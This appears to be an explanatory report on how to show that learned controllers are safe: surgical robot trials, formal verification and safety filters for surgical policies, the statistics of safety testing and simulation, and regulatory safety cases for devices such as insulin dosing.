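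Proofs about single decisions are already practical for some of these policies, and researchers have applied formal verification to a learned policy for retracting tissue in surgery. On a tokamak, engineers could check that a vertical controller always pushes the plasma back towards the centre when it is more than 2 cm away. This would catch a policy that pushes the wrong way in a rarely visited state, but it wouldn't show that the coils can act quickly enough to save the plasma.

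## What evidence is there that a surgical robot can learn to operate safely?

Surgical robots trained with machine learning have completed parts of an operation on organs removed from pigs and, with a surgeon's help, on a few live rabbits. These trials were small and mainly measured whether the robot completed its task. Separate research on safety guarantees has kept instruments out of marked regions, mostly in simulation. These methods depend on a person or another system to locate the anatomy the instrument must avoid.

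### How much the robot decides

Surgeons and engineers grade surgical robots from level 0 (fully manual) to level 5 (complete autonomy), a scale that *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Gastric Cancer Surgery* compares to the one for self-driving cars. At level 1, the robot guides or restrains an instrument that the surgeon moves. At level 2, it performs a task that the surgeon hands over, such as sewing a row of stitches. At level 3, it also proposes a plan, which a surgeon approves. *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* describes a level 4 robot as one that makes its own plan, carries it out and adjusts it while a surgeon oversees the work. Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*.

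A robot's level of autonomy describes who makes the decisions, not how good those decisions are. But at each higher level the surgeon has fewer chances to catch a mistake, so there must be stronger evidence that the robot is safe.

### Why tissue is hard to model

Organs move with every breath and change shape when an instrument touches them, whereas a tokamak's coils stay fixed. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy* adds that anatomy varies between patients and that organs can be hard to tell apart because their textures are similar. Blood can cover the camera's view within seconds. Tissue hides what is behind it, so a robot may have to cut towards a vessel it can't see.

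A controller therefore needs limits on several quantities at once:

| Quantity | Possible harm | Why the limit is hard to set |
|---|---|---|
| Force | Torn or crushed tissue | The safe force depends on the tissue |
| Distance to vessels and nerves | Bleeding, loss of function | They move and may be hidden |
| Instrument workspace | Collisions with bone or other organs | The whole instrument matters, not just its tip |
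| Tool speed | Too little time to stop | Slower movement makes the operation longer |
| Cutting current | Burns, unintended cuts | The robot must know what the instrument is holding |

Limiting one quantity doesn't necessarily limit the others. Suppose a robot may pull tissue by at most 10 mm. If the tissue resists with 0.1 newtons per millimetre, the force reaches 1 newton, but if the tissue is five times as stiff, it reaches 5 newtons. Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery*, therefore gave force measurements to policies that learned from human demonstrations how to pull tissue aside. These measurements can help a policy choose a suitable force, but they don't cap the force.

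### From STAR to SRT-H

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) joined cut ends of intestine in four live pigs in 2022. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* reports that its needle placement, stitch spacing and stitch size were more consistent than those of expert surgeons in the same controlled setting. *Artificial intelligence in improving the outcome of surgical treatment in colorectal cancer* reports that, in tests in live animals, STAR placed about 66% of stitches correctly at the first attempt and the rest needed correction. The two findings are compatible, because a robot that repositions its needle before completing a stitch can still produce an even row.

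STAR's results are not evidence about learned policies. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* that the robot relied on planners that engineers designed and on markers in the tissue. It also needed a highly controlled environment and followed a predetermined plan, according to Neuroscience News' *Robot Achieves Complex Surgery Autonomously Through AI Training*.

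*SRT-H* replaced that plan with its two imitation-trained networks. The planning network sends the movement network instructions in words, either the next task or a correction such as moving an arm to the left. The system clips and cuts the duct and artery, which is one step of gallbladder removal. It did this on all eight test gallbladders without human intervention, although the newsletter *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* mentions "routine help from humans".

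GDN Online reports that the test organs were gallbladders and livers removed from pigs. Such organs don't breathe or bleed, so the test left out two of the main dangers of a real operation. Eight successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. A run can count as a success even if the robot made errors and corrected them, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the robot came close to causing damage.

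Being able to correct errors is still valuable, because imitation policies tend to drift away from what they were shown. *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset for the same step, therefore includes recoveries from errors as well as good executions. It has more than 18,000 demonstrations from 34 gallbladder removals on pig organs, divided into 17 tasks.

### An appendix removed from a live animal

Yee and colleagues tested imitation learning in live animals. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. A policy trained on these demonstrations then controlled two robot arms, with live cutting current available, on four other rabbits and completed the operation in three of them.

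The surgeon had to tell the policy which phase the operation was in, because the network meant to identify the phase from video failed with the endoscope that the team used on the test animals. The three successes therefore depended on the surgeon as well as the policy.

The cutting current could switch on only if the policy made two strong enough requests in a row, the cutting instrument's jaws were closed, the system was armed and an operator had given permission. These checks would stop a brief faulty command, but none of the automatic ones tests whether the tissue between the jaws is the appendix, so the surgeon has to check that. The team also capped the instruments' speed at 50 mm per second, less than half the top speeds in the surgeon's demonstrations.

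To choose the policy, they compared 31 designs in a physics simulator built from scans of a rabbit's organs. A run failed if the shaft of an instrument moved more than 10 mm from the point where it entered the body, which happened when the policy pushed too hard. Designs that matched the surgeon's recorded actions more closely tended to be less safe in these closed-loop runs. Selecting the policy by its agreement with the surgeon, the measure used for GLUCOSE's insulin doses, would therefore have tended to lead to a more dangerous choice.

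The researchers also withheld from the policy the measurement of how far the instrument's jaws were open. When the policy had this measurement, it learned to keep closed jaws closed, because they usually stayed closed in the demonstrations, and it relied less on what was happening in the operation. Gross suspected a similar fault in the sepsis policy that depended heavily on the previous dose.

### How much reinforcement learning has contributed

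The strongest results above come from engineered planning and imitation, and reinforcement learning has had a smaller role outside simulation. Yee and colleagues describe earlier work by Long and colleagues, who trained policies in simulation and used them on a live animal for three assisting tasks that involved no cutting current: pulling tissue aside, picking up gauze and placing clips. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review, reports that SurgicAI completed more than half of its long suturing tasks by dividing them among several policies, whereas a single policy failed.

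Even simple surgical tasks are difficult to learn by trial and error alone. Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, compare learning methods in SurRoL, a simulator for the da Vinci Research Kit, a research version of a widely used surgical robot. Two standard reinforcement learning algorithms learned to move an instrument to a needle, but never picked up the needle, retrieved gauze or moved a block between pegs. DEX, which also learns from expert demonstrations, succeeded at these three tasks in 94%, 73% and 73% of runs, respectively. The standard algorithms probably failed because a program exploring at random almost never completes the whole sequence of steps, so it is almost never rewarded for success.

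### Keeping an instrument inside its workspace

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, Pore, Corsi and colleagues (2021) trained a policy to lift fat off a simulated kidney and expose a tumour. The instrument moved in steps of half a millimetre. The policy lost reward if the instrument left a set workspace or an arm touched an organ. These penalties were meant to keep the instrument away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine.

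A verifier then checked the policy against 11 limits on movement. For each limit, it divided the range of possible inputs into small pieces and calculated the share of the range in which the policy would choose a forbidden direction. This share averaged 3.07% for the policy trained with penalties and 27.02% for one trained without them. The penalties barely affected how much of the tumour the policy exposed.

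The average does not show where the danger was. The safer policy had no violations of nine limits, but on the side of the spine it would choose a forbidden direction in 24.4% of the range. Verification was useful because it found this weakness, but it did not prove the policy safe.

Pore and colleagues also call the violation rate an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That would be true only if the instrument's probability of being in a dangerous part of the range were no greater than that part's share of the range. The instrument rarely entered the dangerous states in 1,000 simulated runs, which is reassuring test evidence but does not amount to a proof.

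Training a policy to avoid some hazards can worsen others that engineers left off the list. A policy trained on only three of the limits never violated them, but it violated another limit over the entire range, while the policy trained without any limits violated it over 30% of the range.

### Three verified policies out of 300

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used verification to choose among trained policies. Each policy steers a simulated camera through a colon. It receives a four-by-four grid of brightness values and chooses to turn up, down, left or right, or to go straight on. A bright area usually means the wall is close, so the researchers required the policy never to turn towards one.

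They trained policies with ordinary reinforcement learning and with a constrained method that limited the expected contact with the wall to 500 time steps per run. Both methods reached the end of every simulated colon. Verification of 300 policies from each method gave a very different picture:

| Forbidden turn | Ordinary policies that could make it | Constrained policies that could make it |
|---|---|---|
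| Up | 300 | 221 |
| Down | 246 | 198 |
| Left | 80 | 53 |
| Right | 167 | 161 |
| Policies with no forbidden turn | 0 | 3 |

The constraint helped, but 297 of the 300 constrained policies still failed, as one would expect when a constraint limits average contact but doesn't forbid any particular action. In one ordinary policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18 on a scale of 0 to 1 turned a safe action into a dangerous one.

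The safety proof for the three remaining policies covers only images in which the squares near the wall have a brightness of at least 0.8 and the clear squares at most 0.6, so it doesn't apply to a wall with a brightness of 0.75. It also assumes that brightness indicates distance. Fluid, a polyp or a change in lighting could make that assumption false. Corsi and colleagues leave these effects to later work, but they describe the policies as completely safe, which is too strong.

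### A safety filter with a learned model

Hu and colleagues add a safety filter to a surgical policy, which can come from reinforcement learning, imitation or a conventional path follower. The filter uses a control barrier function, as described earlier, but learns its model of the robot's motion from 100 demonstrations of each task. Because the learned model has errors, the filter tightens the usual condition:

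$$\nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) - |\nabla h(x)|\,E + k\,h(x) \ge 0.$$

Here $E$ is the largest error recorded in the model's prediction of how fast the state changes. For an instrument approaching tissue, $E$ plays the same role as the maximum speed error of 1 mm per second in the earlier example. The filter also requires the condition to hold for every state close to the measured one. A second constraint keeps the robot near states that occurred in the demonstrations, where the model should be more accurate.

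The researchers placed a sphere or a cylinder in the robot's way as a no-go zone. The table shows some of their simulated results, each averaged over 60 runs.

| Task and zone | Policy | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Completed without collision, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up needle, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 98% | 0% | 87% |
| Pick up needle, cylinder | Imitation | 100% | 5% | 12% |
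| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | Reinforcement learning | 72% | 0% | 68% |
| Retrieve gauze, cylinder | Imitation | 75% | 18% | 20% |
| Reach needle, cylinder | Path follower | 92% | 17% | 27% |
| Move block, sphere | Imitation | 100% | 0% | 97% |

With the filter, the reinforcement learning policy had no collisions in any of the eight combinations of task and zone. In 10 trials of picking up a needle or gauze on the real robot, it entered the zone every time without the filter and never with it. In the second row of the table, the filter prevented most collisions but also most successes. At least 83% of those filtered runs ended with neither a collision nor a completed task, and a robot that stalls can be dangerous if the patient is bleeding.

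Hu and colleagues prove that a robot that starts outside the zone never enters it if the model's error never exceeds $E$. They argue that staying near the demonstrations keeps the error within this bound. But $E$ is only the largest error seen so far, and a larger one can occur even in familiar states, for example when the instrument meets unexpected resistance. The remaining collisions in the table suggest that at least one condition of the proof failed in practice. The model's error may have exceeded $E$, or the cause may be that the filter acts at intervals, while the proof treats time as continuous.

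The zone also applies only to the instrument's tip, so the shaft could cross the zone while the tip stays outside. The filter doesn't limit force either. Engineers could add constraints on the shaft and on force, but more constraints make it more likely that no permitted action remains.

### Virtual fixtures

Surgeons can use similar protection while operating a robot by hand. A *virtual fixture* is a software boundary that makes the robot resist movement into a forbidden region or guides the instrument along a chosen path. *SlicerROS2* (2025) shows how software could build one around a tumour from a medical image and send it to a robot that the surgeon holds.

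This could be useful in lymph-node removal, because the nodes often lie along large vessels. The software could mark the vessel on a scan, add a margin of a few millimetres and push back when the instrument reaches the margin. But if a node touches the vessel, a margin wide enough to protect the vessel would also stop the surgeon from removing the node, so the surgeon would have to override the fixture where the risk is highest.

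Fixtures can improve accuracy as well as block dangerous movements. In *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020), operators using them followed a cutting path more accurately and controlled depth better than with ordinary remote control. *Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) combines fixtures with a barrier function for removing early cancers through an endoscope. The method doesn't need a full model of the robot's motion, but it relies on a stable lower-level controller that follows speed commands. If the instrument lags behind its commands, as flexible endoscopes can, the method has to allow for the lag.

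### Who tells the filter where the vessel is?

A filter can enforce a distance from a vessel only if the vessel's location is known. Pore and colleagues assume the anatomy is known from scans taken before the operation. Hu and colleagues set their zones by hand and leave detecting them from camera images to future work. A virtual fixture depends on *registration*, the alignment of the scan with the patient on the table, but tissue can move afterward.

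The errors can be large compared with the margins surgeons need, even when the robot is only locating its own instrument from video. For this task, Yee and colleagues cite errors of 2.6–3.0 mm for the best methods without markers when the view is clear, and 5.4–12.4 mm when it is partly blocked. In their simulator, the policy lifted the appendix in 81% of runs, but in only 19% when an uncorrected sensor delay caused a depth error of about 2.7 mm.

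Suppose the true distance between instrument and vessel must be at least 2 mm. If the instrument's position can be wrong by up to $e_i$ and the vessel's by up to $e_v$, the filter must require

$$D_{\text{measured}} \ge 2 + e_i + e_v.$$

If the errors could reach 3 mm and 5 mm, the instrument would have to stay 10 mm away from the vessel, which would rule out much of the surgery near it. The calculation also requires maximum errors, but tracking studies usually report averages or medians, and half of all errors are at least as large as the median.

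The guarantees above address parts of this problem. Hu and colleagues' filter allows for a range of instrument positions around the measured one, and Corsi and colleagues' verifier checks every combination of brightness values within its ranges, but neither establishes how far the estimated position of a vessel can be from the real one. Engineers could measure that error on many patients and choose a margin that covers, say, 99% of cases. This would give a probability instead of a worst-case bound, and it would apply only to patients and cameras like those in the study. The phase-recognition network's failure on the rabbits shows that a change of endoscope can make a network fail.

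If the vision system misses a vessel, the filter has no region to protect, so no margin can help. Better sensors can reduce this risk. Markers made tissue easier for STAR to track, and ultrasound can show some vessels below the surface. Until a robot can detect vessels reliably, a surgeon can confirm the marked regions before each cut and stop the robot when the tissue moves. The filter then still protects against errors by the policy, but the surgeon is responsible for noticing what the camera has missed.

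## How much testing does it take to show that a controller is safe enough?

About 300 test runs without a failure can show, with 95% confidence, that a controller fails in fewer than 1 run in 100. Demonstrating the failure rates that industry expects of protective equipment would take thousands of years on a single plant. A simulator can supply more runs, but the result depends on whether failures occur under the same conditions in the simulator as on the plant, which only trials on the plant can show.

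### What a clean record shows

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of its runs, independently from one run to the next. The probability of $n$ runs without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. If this is below 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck, so an engineer who sees one can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives the upper limit on the failure rate:

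$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $3/n$ works for large $n$ because $-\ln 0.05$ is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls it the rule of three and limits it to samples above 30. For the eight gallbladders in the SRT-H trial, the exact formula gives 31%, while $3/n$ gives 37.5%.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean testing needed |
|---|---|
| Fails in fewer than 1 run in 10 | 29 runs |
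| Fails in fewer than 1 run in 100 | 299 runs |
| Fails in fewer than 1 run in 10,000 | About 30,000 runs |
| Fewer than $10^{-7}$ dangerous failures per hour | About $3 \times 10^7$ hours, or 3,400 years |

The last row assumes a constant failure rate per hour, and a continuously operating safety function must stay below $10^{-7}$ to reach SIL 3. If a single failure occurs during testing, each claim requires more testing, because the upper limit rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. The third row would then take about 47,000 runs.

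A record with no failures is good evidence of safety only if the search for failures was thorough. An insulin trial that counted only the episodes patients noticed would miss low glucose during sleep. Some harms also happen without the controller, so a trial shouldn't aim for zero. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. Finding no liver problems among them would have meant a rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases in such patients even without the drug, so they added a comparison group. A trial of learned insulin dosing would need one for the same reason.

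Engineers can reduce the testing needed by splitting the safety claim between the controller and a separate protection system. Suppose the protection system has to intervene less than once in 10,000 hours, and it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 interventions. Dangerous failures then occur less than $10^{-7}$ times per hour. Testing the two claims takes about 30,000 hours and 3,000 interventions, instead of 30 million hours. This works only if the protection system is as reliable in the situations the controller creates as it was in the tests.

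### What a simulator has to get right

Wang and colleagues built a simulator for TCV ramp-downs that could complete 30,000 runs in about three seconds, but a trajectory that passed in simulation failed on the machine. Many simulated runs support a claim about the plant only under three assumptions.

The test conditions must come from the same distribution that the controller will face in use. If virtual patients never skip a meal, 30,000 simulated days without a failure don't show how the controller performs when real patients skip one. If real patients skip a meal on one day in 100, a policy that fails on every such day would have a real failure rate of 1%.

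The simulator must also show a failure wherever the real plant would fail. A simulator with the wrong friction or drug response can still be useful, as long as its errors don't make failures look like successes.

Finally, the policy must not change between runs. Luo and colleagues retrained their chiller networks daily, so each day's record came from a slightly different controller. Choosing among policies after testing them causes a related problem. A policy with a failure rate at the limit has a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure, so if engineers test 20 such policies, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

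### Guarantees from random samples

Statistical guarantees for controllers often take the form "with confidence $1-\beta$, the violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$". The bound $\varepsilon$ limits the probability of a violation in a future run, and $\beta$ is the chance that the sample was misleading. *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) calls such a result "probably approximately correct", or PAC.

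*Statistical model checking* is the most direct way to bound the probability that a controller violates a safety rule. A program runs the policy on random simulated scenarios and checks each run against a precise rule, such as "glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL". If all $N$ runs pass and $(1-\varepsilon)^N \le \beta$, then with confidence $1-\beta$ the probability of a violation is at most $\varepsilon$. For $\varepsilon = \beta = 1\%$, 459 passing runs are enough. The method assumes that the simulator's random model of the world is correct, which is usually its weak point.

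*Scenario optimisation* uses the samples to choose a design as well as to judge it. An engineer may want the smallest safety margin that works for every possible disturbance. The method replaces "every possible disturbance" with $N$ random ones and finds the best design for those. Because the design now fits the sample, it needs more evidence. If the design has $d$ adjustable numbers, then with confidence $1-\beta$ its violation probability is at most $\varepsilon$ when

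$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1} \binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i} \le \beta.$$

With one adjustable number, this is the same as the zero-failure bound. For $\varepsilon = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, adjusting one number requires 299 samples and adjusting ten requires about 1,570.

*Convex Computations for Controlled Safety Invariant Sets of Black-box Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that the classical theorem also requires a *convex* problem. Roughly, this means that any blend of two acceptable designs must also be acceptable. Neural networks violate this assumption, and even if they didn't, a network with 266,280 parameters would need about 27 million samples. The method therefore suits a filter's margin or a simple certificate better than the policy itself, although Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) mention a recent extension to non-convex problems in *Formal Verification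 and Control with Conformal Prediction*.

Counting every adjustable number can demand more samples than necessary, because often only a few samples determine the solution. The *wait-and-judge* variant solves the problem first and then bases the guarantee on how many samples determined the solution. In an example in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), the classical formula required 21,338 samples, and wait-and-judge required far fewer.

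Some certificates contain two probabilities about the plant. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) certifies that, in all but a fraction $\alpha_1$ of states, the system has at least a $1-\alpha_2$ chance of staying safe for one step. With $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ both set to 1%, 95% confidence and ten adjustable numbers, its formula requires about 280,000 samples, which is a lot for a claim about one step. The policy could also be dangerous in the excluded 1% of states. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) likewise warns that a guarantee for most cases may be unsuitable for some safety-critical uses.

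*Conformal prediction* puts a limit on a measured quantity instead of counting failures. Suppose a team runs a surgical policy 99 times on a test rig and repeats each run in simulation. For each pair, they record how much the simulator overstated the instrument's smallest distance from a vessel. Let $R_1, \dots, R_K$ be these errors in increasing order, with $K = 99$. For a failure probability $\delta$, the limit is

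$$C = R_p, \qquad p = \lceil (K+1)(1-\delta) \rceil.$$

With $\delta = 5\%$, $C$ is the 95th smallest error, say 1.4 mm. The next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it is at most 1.4 mm with probability at least 95%. A limit exists only if $K \ge (1-\delta)/\delta$, so $\delta = 1\%$ requires at least 99 pairs and $\delta = 0.01\%$ requires at least 9,999.

This probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the team might have collected. For any one set, the true figure will usually lie between about 90% and 98%. Lindemann and colleagues also give a guarantee in the usual form, that with confidence $1-\beta$ the probability of exceeding the limit is at most $\delta$. Their simplest formula for this replaces $1-\delta$ with $1-\delta+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)/(2K)}$. For $\delta = 1\%$ and $\beta = 5\%$, this formula requires about 15,000 runs. Setting the limit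 at the largest error from 299 runs would give the same guarantee.

The assumption that fails most easily is that the next run will resemble the earlier ones. Adjusting the policy to keep the new margin will lead it to different states, where the errors may be larger. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) describes this shift in closed-loop control. A more robust version of conformal prediction allows for a shift of known maximum size, but a large enough shift makes the limit infinite. Measurements within a run also depend on one another, so each run should count as one data point.

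### Searching for rare failures

Random testing mostly samples ordinary conditions. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that estimating a failure probability near $10^{-r}$ to within 10% takes about $10^{r+2}$ random runs, which is about 100 million runs for a probability of one in a million.

*Falsification* looks for failures directly. An optimiser chooses each new test to bring the plant closer to its limit than the last one, for example by combining a late meal with a sensor error. Any failure it finds is real in the simulator and useful for repairing the controller. But the optimiser doesn't draw its tests from the real distribution, so the number of failures it finds, even if zero, can't be used to estimate the failure rate.

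*Importance sampling*, which off-policy evaluation uses to reweight treatment decisions, can also estimate how often rare failures occur. Engineers choose the test conditions, so they can make difficult ones more common and then weight each failure by the ratio of its conditions' probability in reality to their probability in the tests. Suppose a sensor error follows a normal distribution and the policy fails when the error exceeds four standard deviations. The true failure rate is then about 3 in 100,000. If the test errors are instead centred on four standard deviations, the policy fails in about half the runs, and 1,000 runs estimate the true rate to within about 7%. Random testing would need about 7 million runs for the same precision.

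If the policy also fails when the error is below minus four standard deviations, the true failure rate doubles. The shifted tests almost never reach those errors, so the estimate is half the true value but looks just as precise. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) reports that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. A broad falsification search beforehand can help find those regions.

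*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes *subset simulation*, which splits a rare failure into more frequent steps. For insulin, the program could estimate how often glucose falls below 100, then how often it goes on to fall below 90, and so on. If there are six steps, each with a probability of 0.1, the probability of the failure is one in a million.

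These methods reduce the number of runs, but their estimates depend heavily on the assumed distribution of rare conditions. In the sensor example, a spread 10% larger than assumed would make failures more than four times as common. Engineers may have no data on sensor errors large enough to cause a failure, even if they have plenty on ordinary ones.

### Two training methods with statistical certificates

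Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, use uncertainty about safety to choose the situations in which to train a policy. They first train the policy with a standard algorithm, while training a second network to compress and reconstruct the states the policy encounters. They then use 1,000 sampled trajectories to fit a strict and a generous boundary around the states that seem safe. Further training starts from situations likely to lead into the gap between these boundaries.

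The tests used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, a pole balanced on a cart. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety rule, with 99.9% confidence. Reward is on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First phase only | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| More standard training | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
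| Training on generated scenarios | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 0.96 | 10–19% | 0.95 |

The loss in performance was small, with reward at most 0.02 below the highest of any method tested. The bounds also improved substantially, whereas the same amount of extra standard training barely changed the upper bounds. But the certificate still allows violations in 15–18% of runs, far too many for a drug pump. With no violations in 1,000 runs, the upper limit would be 0.7% at the same confidence, so the small sample isn't the main reason the bounds are high. Prashant and Easwaran also assume that trajectories sampled in training represent those in deployment. They call this assumption trivial, but it excludes the entire simulation-to-reality gap.

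*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines statistical model checking with an evolutionary strategy, which tries random changes to a network's parameters and moves towards those that score well. It trains a policy on a small set of scenarios, tests it on new random ones, adds any failures to the training set and repeats the process until a policy passes. It then certifies, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a safety violation or a score below a declared minimum.

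The tests used simulated walking robots that can fall over. The noisy tests in the table add random errors with a standard deviation of 1% to the sensors and motors.

| Robot | Verified minimum score | Verified minimum with noise | Best average score of an unverified method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 10,978 | 11,888 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 5,766 | 10,133 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 4,722 | 7,397 |
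| Hopper | 3,763 | 3,272 | 4,104 |

The verified policy was ahead on Humanoid and 36% behind on Ant. This comparison overstates how much performance is lost to verification, because it compares a minimum for the verified policy with an average for the other. Verification more clearly increased computing time. Training for Humanoid took nearly 17 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 processor-hours, while the standard methods took 5–20 hours with one graphics processor. On six further tasks with a speed limit, every SMC-ES policy passed with no violations.

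Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 published policies for safety alone, and 19 failed. Repeated testing could let a bad policy pass by luck, and their proof covers only the final test. But they required well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a failure, when 459 would have been enough for one test. A policy that fails 1% of the time has about a 0.004% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so even with 200 attempts, the chance of a false pass would be below 1%.

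The claim that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, is too strong, because the certificate allows a fall in 1% of scenarios. All the results come from simulation, and transfer to real hardware is left for future work.

### Combining a few real trials with many simulated ones

A team with a limited number of real trials can use them to measure the simulator's error. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a robot arm on a sample of tasks and repeat the same tasks in simulation. They then simulate many more. In the simplest version, with $n$ pairs and $N$ extra simulations, the estimated real score is

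$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \text{sim}_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\text{real}_i - \text{sim}_i).$$

If simulated runs average 0.80 but real runs score 0.10 lower than the simulated runs paired with them, the estimate is 0.70. With 60 pairs and 700 extra simulations, the 90% confidence interval for one policy was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. By the team's measure of trials saved, matching this width with real trials alone would have taken over 25% more hardware effort than the combined method.

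For a second policy, the benefit depended on how the tests were chosen. When real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.59, the method needed about 20% fewer real trials. With different starting positions for the objects, the correlation was close to zero and simulation gave no benefit. Engineers should therefore check the correlation on a few pairs of real and simulated trials before running a large number of simulations. Even with a good simulator, the interval stopped shrinking after about 5,000 extra simulations, because they did not remove the uncertainty in the correction.

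These experiments estimated average performance. For rare failures, the number of real trials matters even more, as the surgical example shows. Let $M_{\text{sim}}$ be the instrument's smallest distance beyond its safety limit in a simulated run. A real run can violate the limit only if the simulator overstates the distance by more than $C$ or if $M_{\text{sim}}$ is itself below $C$. So

$$\Pr(\text{real violation}) \le \delta + \Pr(M_{\text{sim}} < C).$$

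More simulation can make the second term very small, but $\delta$ can't be lower than $1/(K+1)$. With 99 real runs, the bound can't go below 1%, even after a billion simulations. Improving on that requires more real runs or a justified assumption about how large the simulator's error can be.

### Evidence from service

Controllers in service can accumulate evidence much faster than a trial. Ten thousand insulin pumps in continuous use reach $3 \times 10^7$ hours in about four months. But patients bear the risk meanwhile, and hours from one patient are weaker evidence than the same number of hours spread across many patients.

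A large total can also hide a small group at higher risk. If none of 10,000 users has a severe episode, the upper limit on the risk is 0.03% per user over that period. For the 100 of them who have kidney disease, it is 3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, recommends calculating such limits for subgroups. It also notes that official guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. The same caution applies to complaints about controllers, because users may not report problems. Automatic logs are better evidence, especially if they record how close each run came to its limit and how often the safety filter intervened. If these figures are worse than the simulator predicted, engineers can find the error before it causes harm.

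When a failure occurs, engineers have to find its cause before they recalculate the failure rate. If it was a rare event under conditions the tests covered, the safety claim may still hold with a higher upper limit on that rate. If it came from conditions missing from the tests, such as an illness that no virtual patient had, even a large number of earlier runs can't support a claim about those conditions. Engineers then have to restrict the controller's use or test it under the new conditions.

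Repairing the policy creates a new controller, and earlier test results don't automatically apply to it. Every later test should include the case that failed, but passing it adds little statistical evidence because the engineers designed the repair to pass it. They need new random runs to support a claim about the new controller's failure rate. Evidence for a separate, unchanged protection system can remain valid, provided that the repaired policy doesn't put that system in situations it wasn't tested in.

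## What must be shown to a regulator before a learned controller may act?

A manufacturer must show that the whole system, including the sensor, the fallback and the person using the device, is safe enough for a stated use. US and EU medical device rules allow learned controllers in principle, but neither sets a maximum failure rate, so the manufacturer must propose and defend a safety standard. In a nuclear reactor, a learned controller is easiest to justify when the reactor has a separate protection system that doesn't depend on the controller.

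### The safety case

Proofs, simulations and trials support different claims, and someone has to explain how they fit together. A *safety case* does this with four parts: a claim about what is safe, for whom and under which conditions; an argument that divides this claim into smaller ones; evidence for each smaller claim; and the assumptions the argument relies on. FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2014.

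Suppose a company has trained an insulin-dosing policy, frozen it and added a safety filter. The device is for adults with type 1 diabetes who use a specific sensor and pump. The company claims that the device causes fewer than one severe episode of low glucose per 100 user-years.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The policy proposes a dangerous dose at most once per user-year | Random simulated runs, logs from a trial | Virtual patients resemble real users |
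| The filter misses at most 1 in 500 of these doses | Proof on a glucose model, tests of the finished software | One unit never lowers glucose by more than a stated amount |
| The device detects sensor faults and falls back in time | Bench tests with deliberate faults | The tests include the faults that occur in use |
| Users respond correctly when the device hands over | Study of users in realistic conditions | People behave the same way at home |
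| No important hazard is missing from the list | Clinical trial, monitoring after sale | Trial participants resemble later users |

If every missed dose causes an episode, the first two claims allow $100 \times 1/500 = 0.2$ episodes per 100 user-years. The company might allow 0.4 for sensor faults and 0.2 for failed handovers, which leaves 0.2 of the total of 1 for hazards that nobody has identified. To check that total directly in a trial at 95% confidence, the company would need 300 user-years without a severe episode, such as 1,200 people for three months. The RL-DITR treatment trial supplied 80 patient-days, or about 0.22 patient-years.

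Off-policy evaluation doesn't appear in the table because it can't establish any of these claims. It can help to justify starting a trial.

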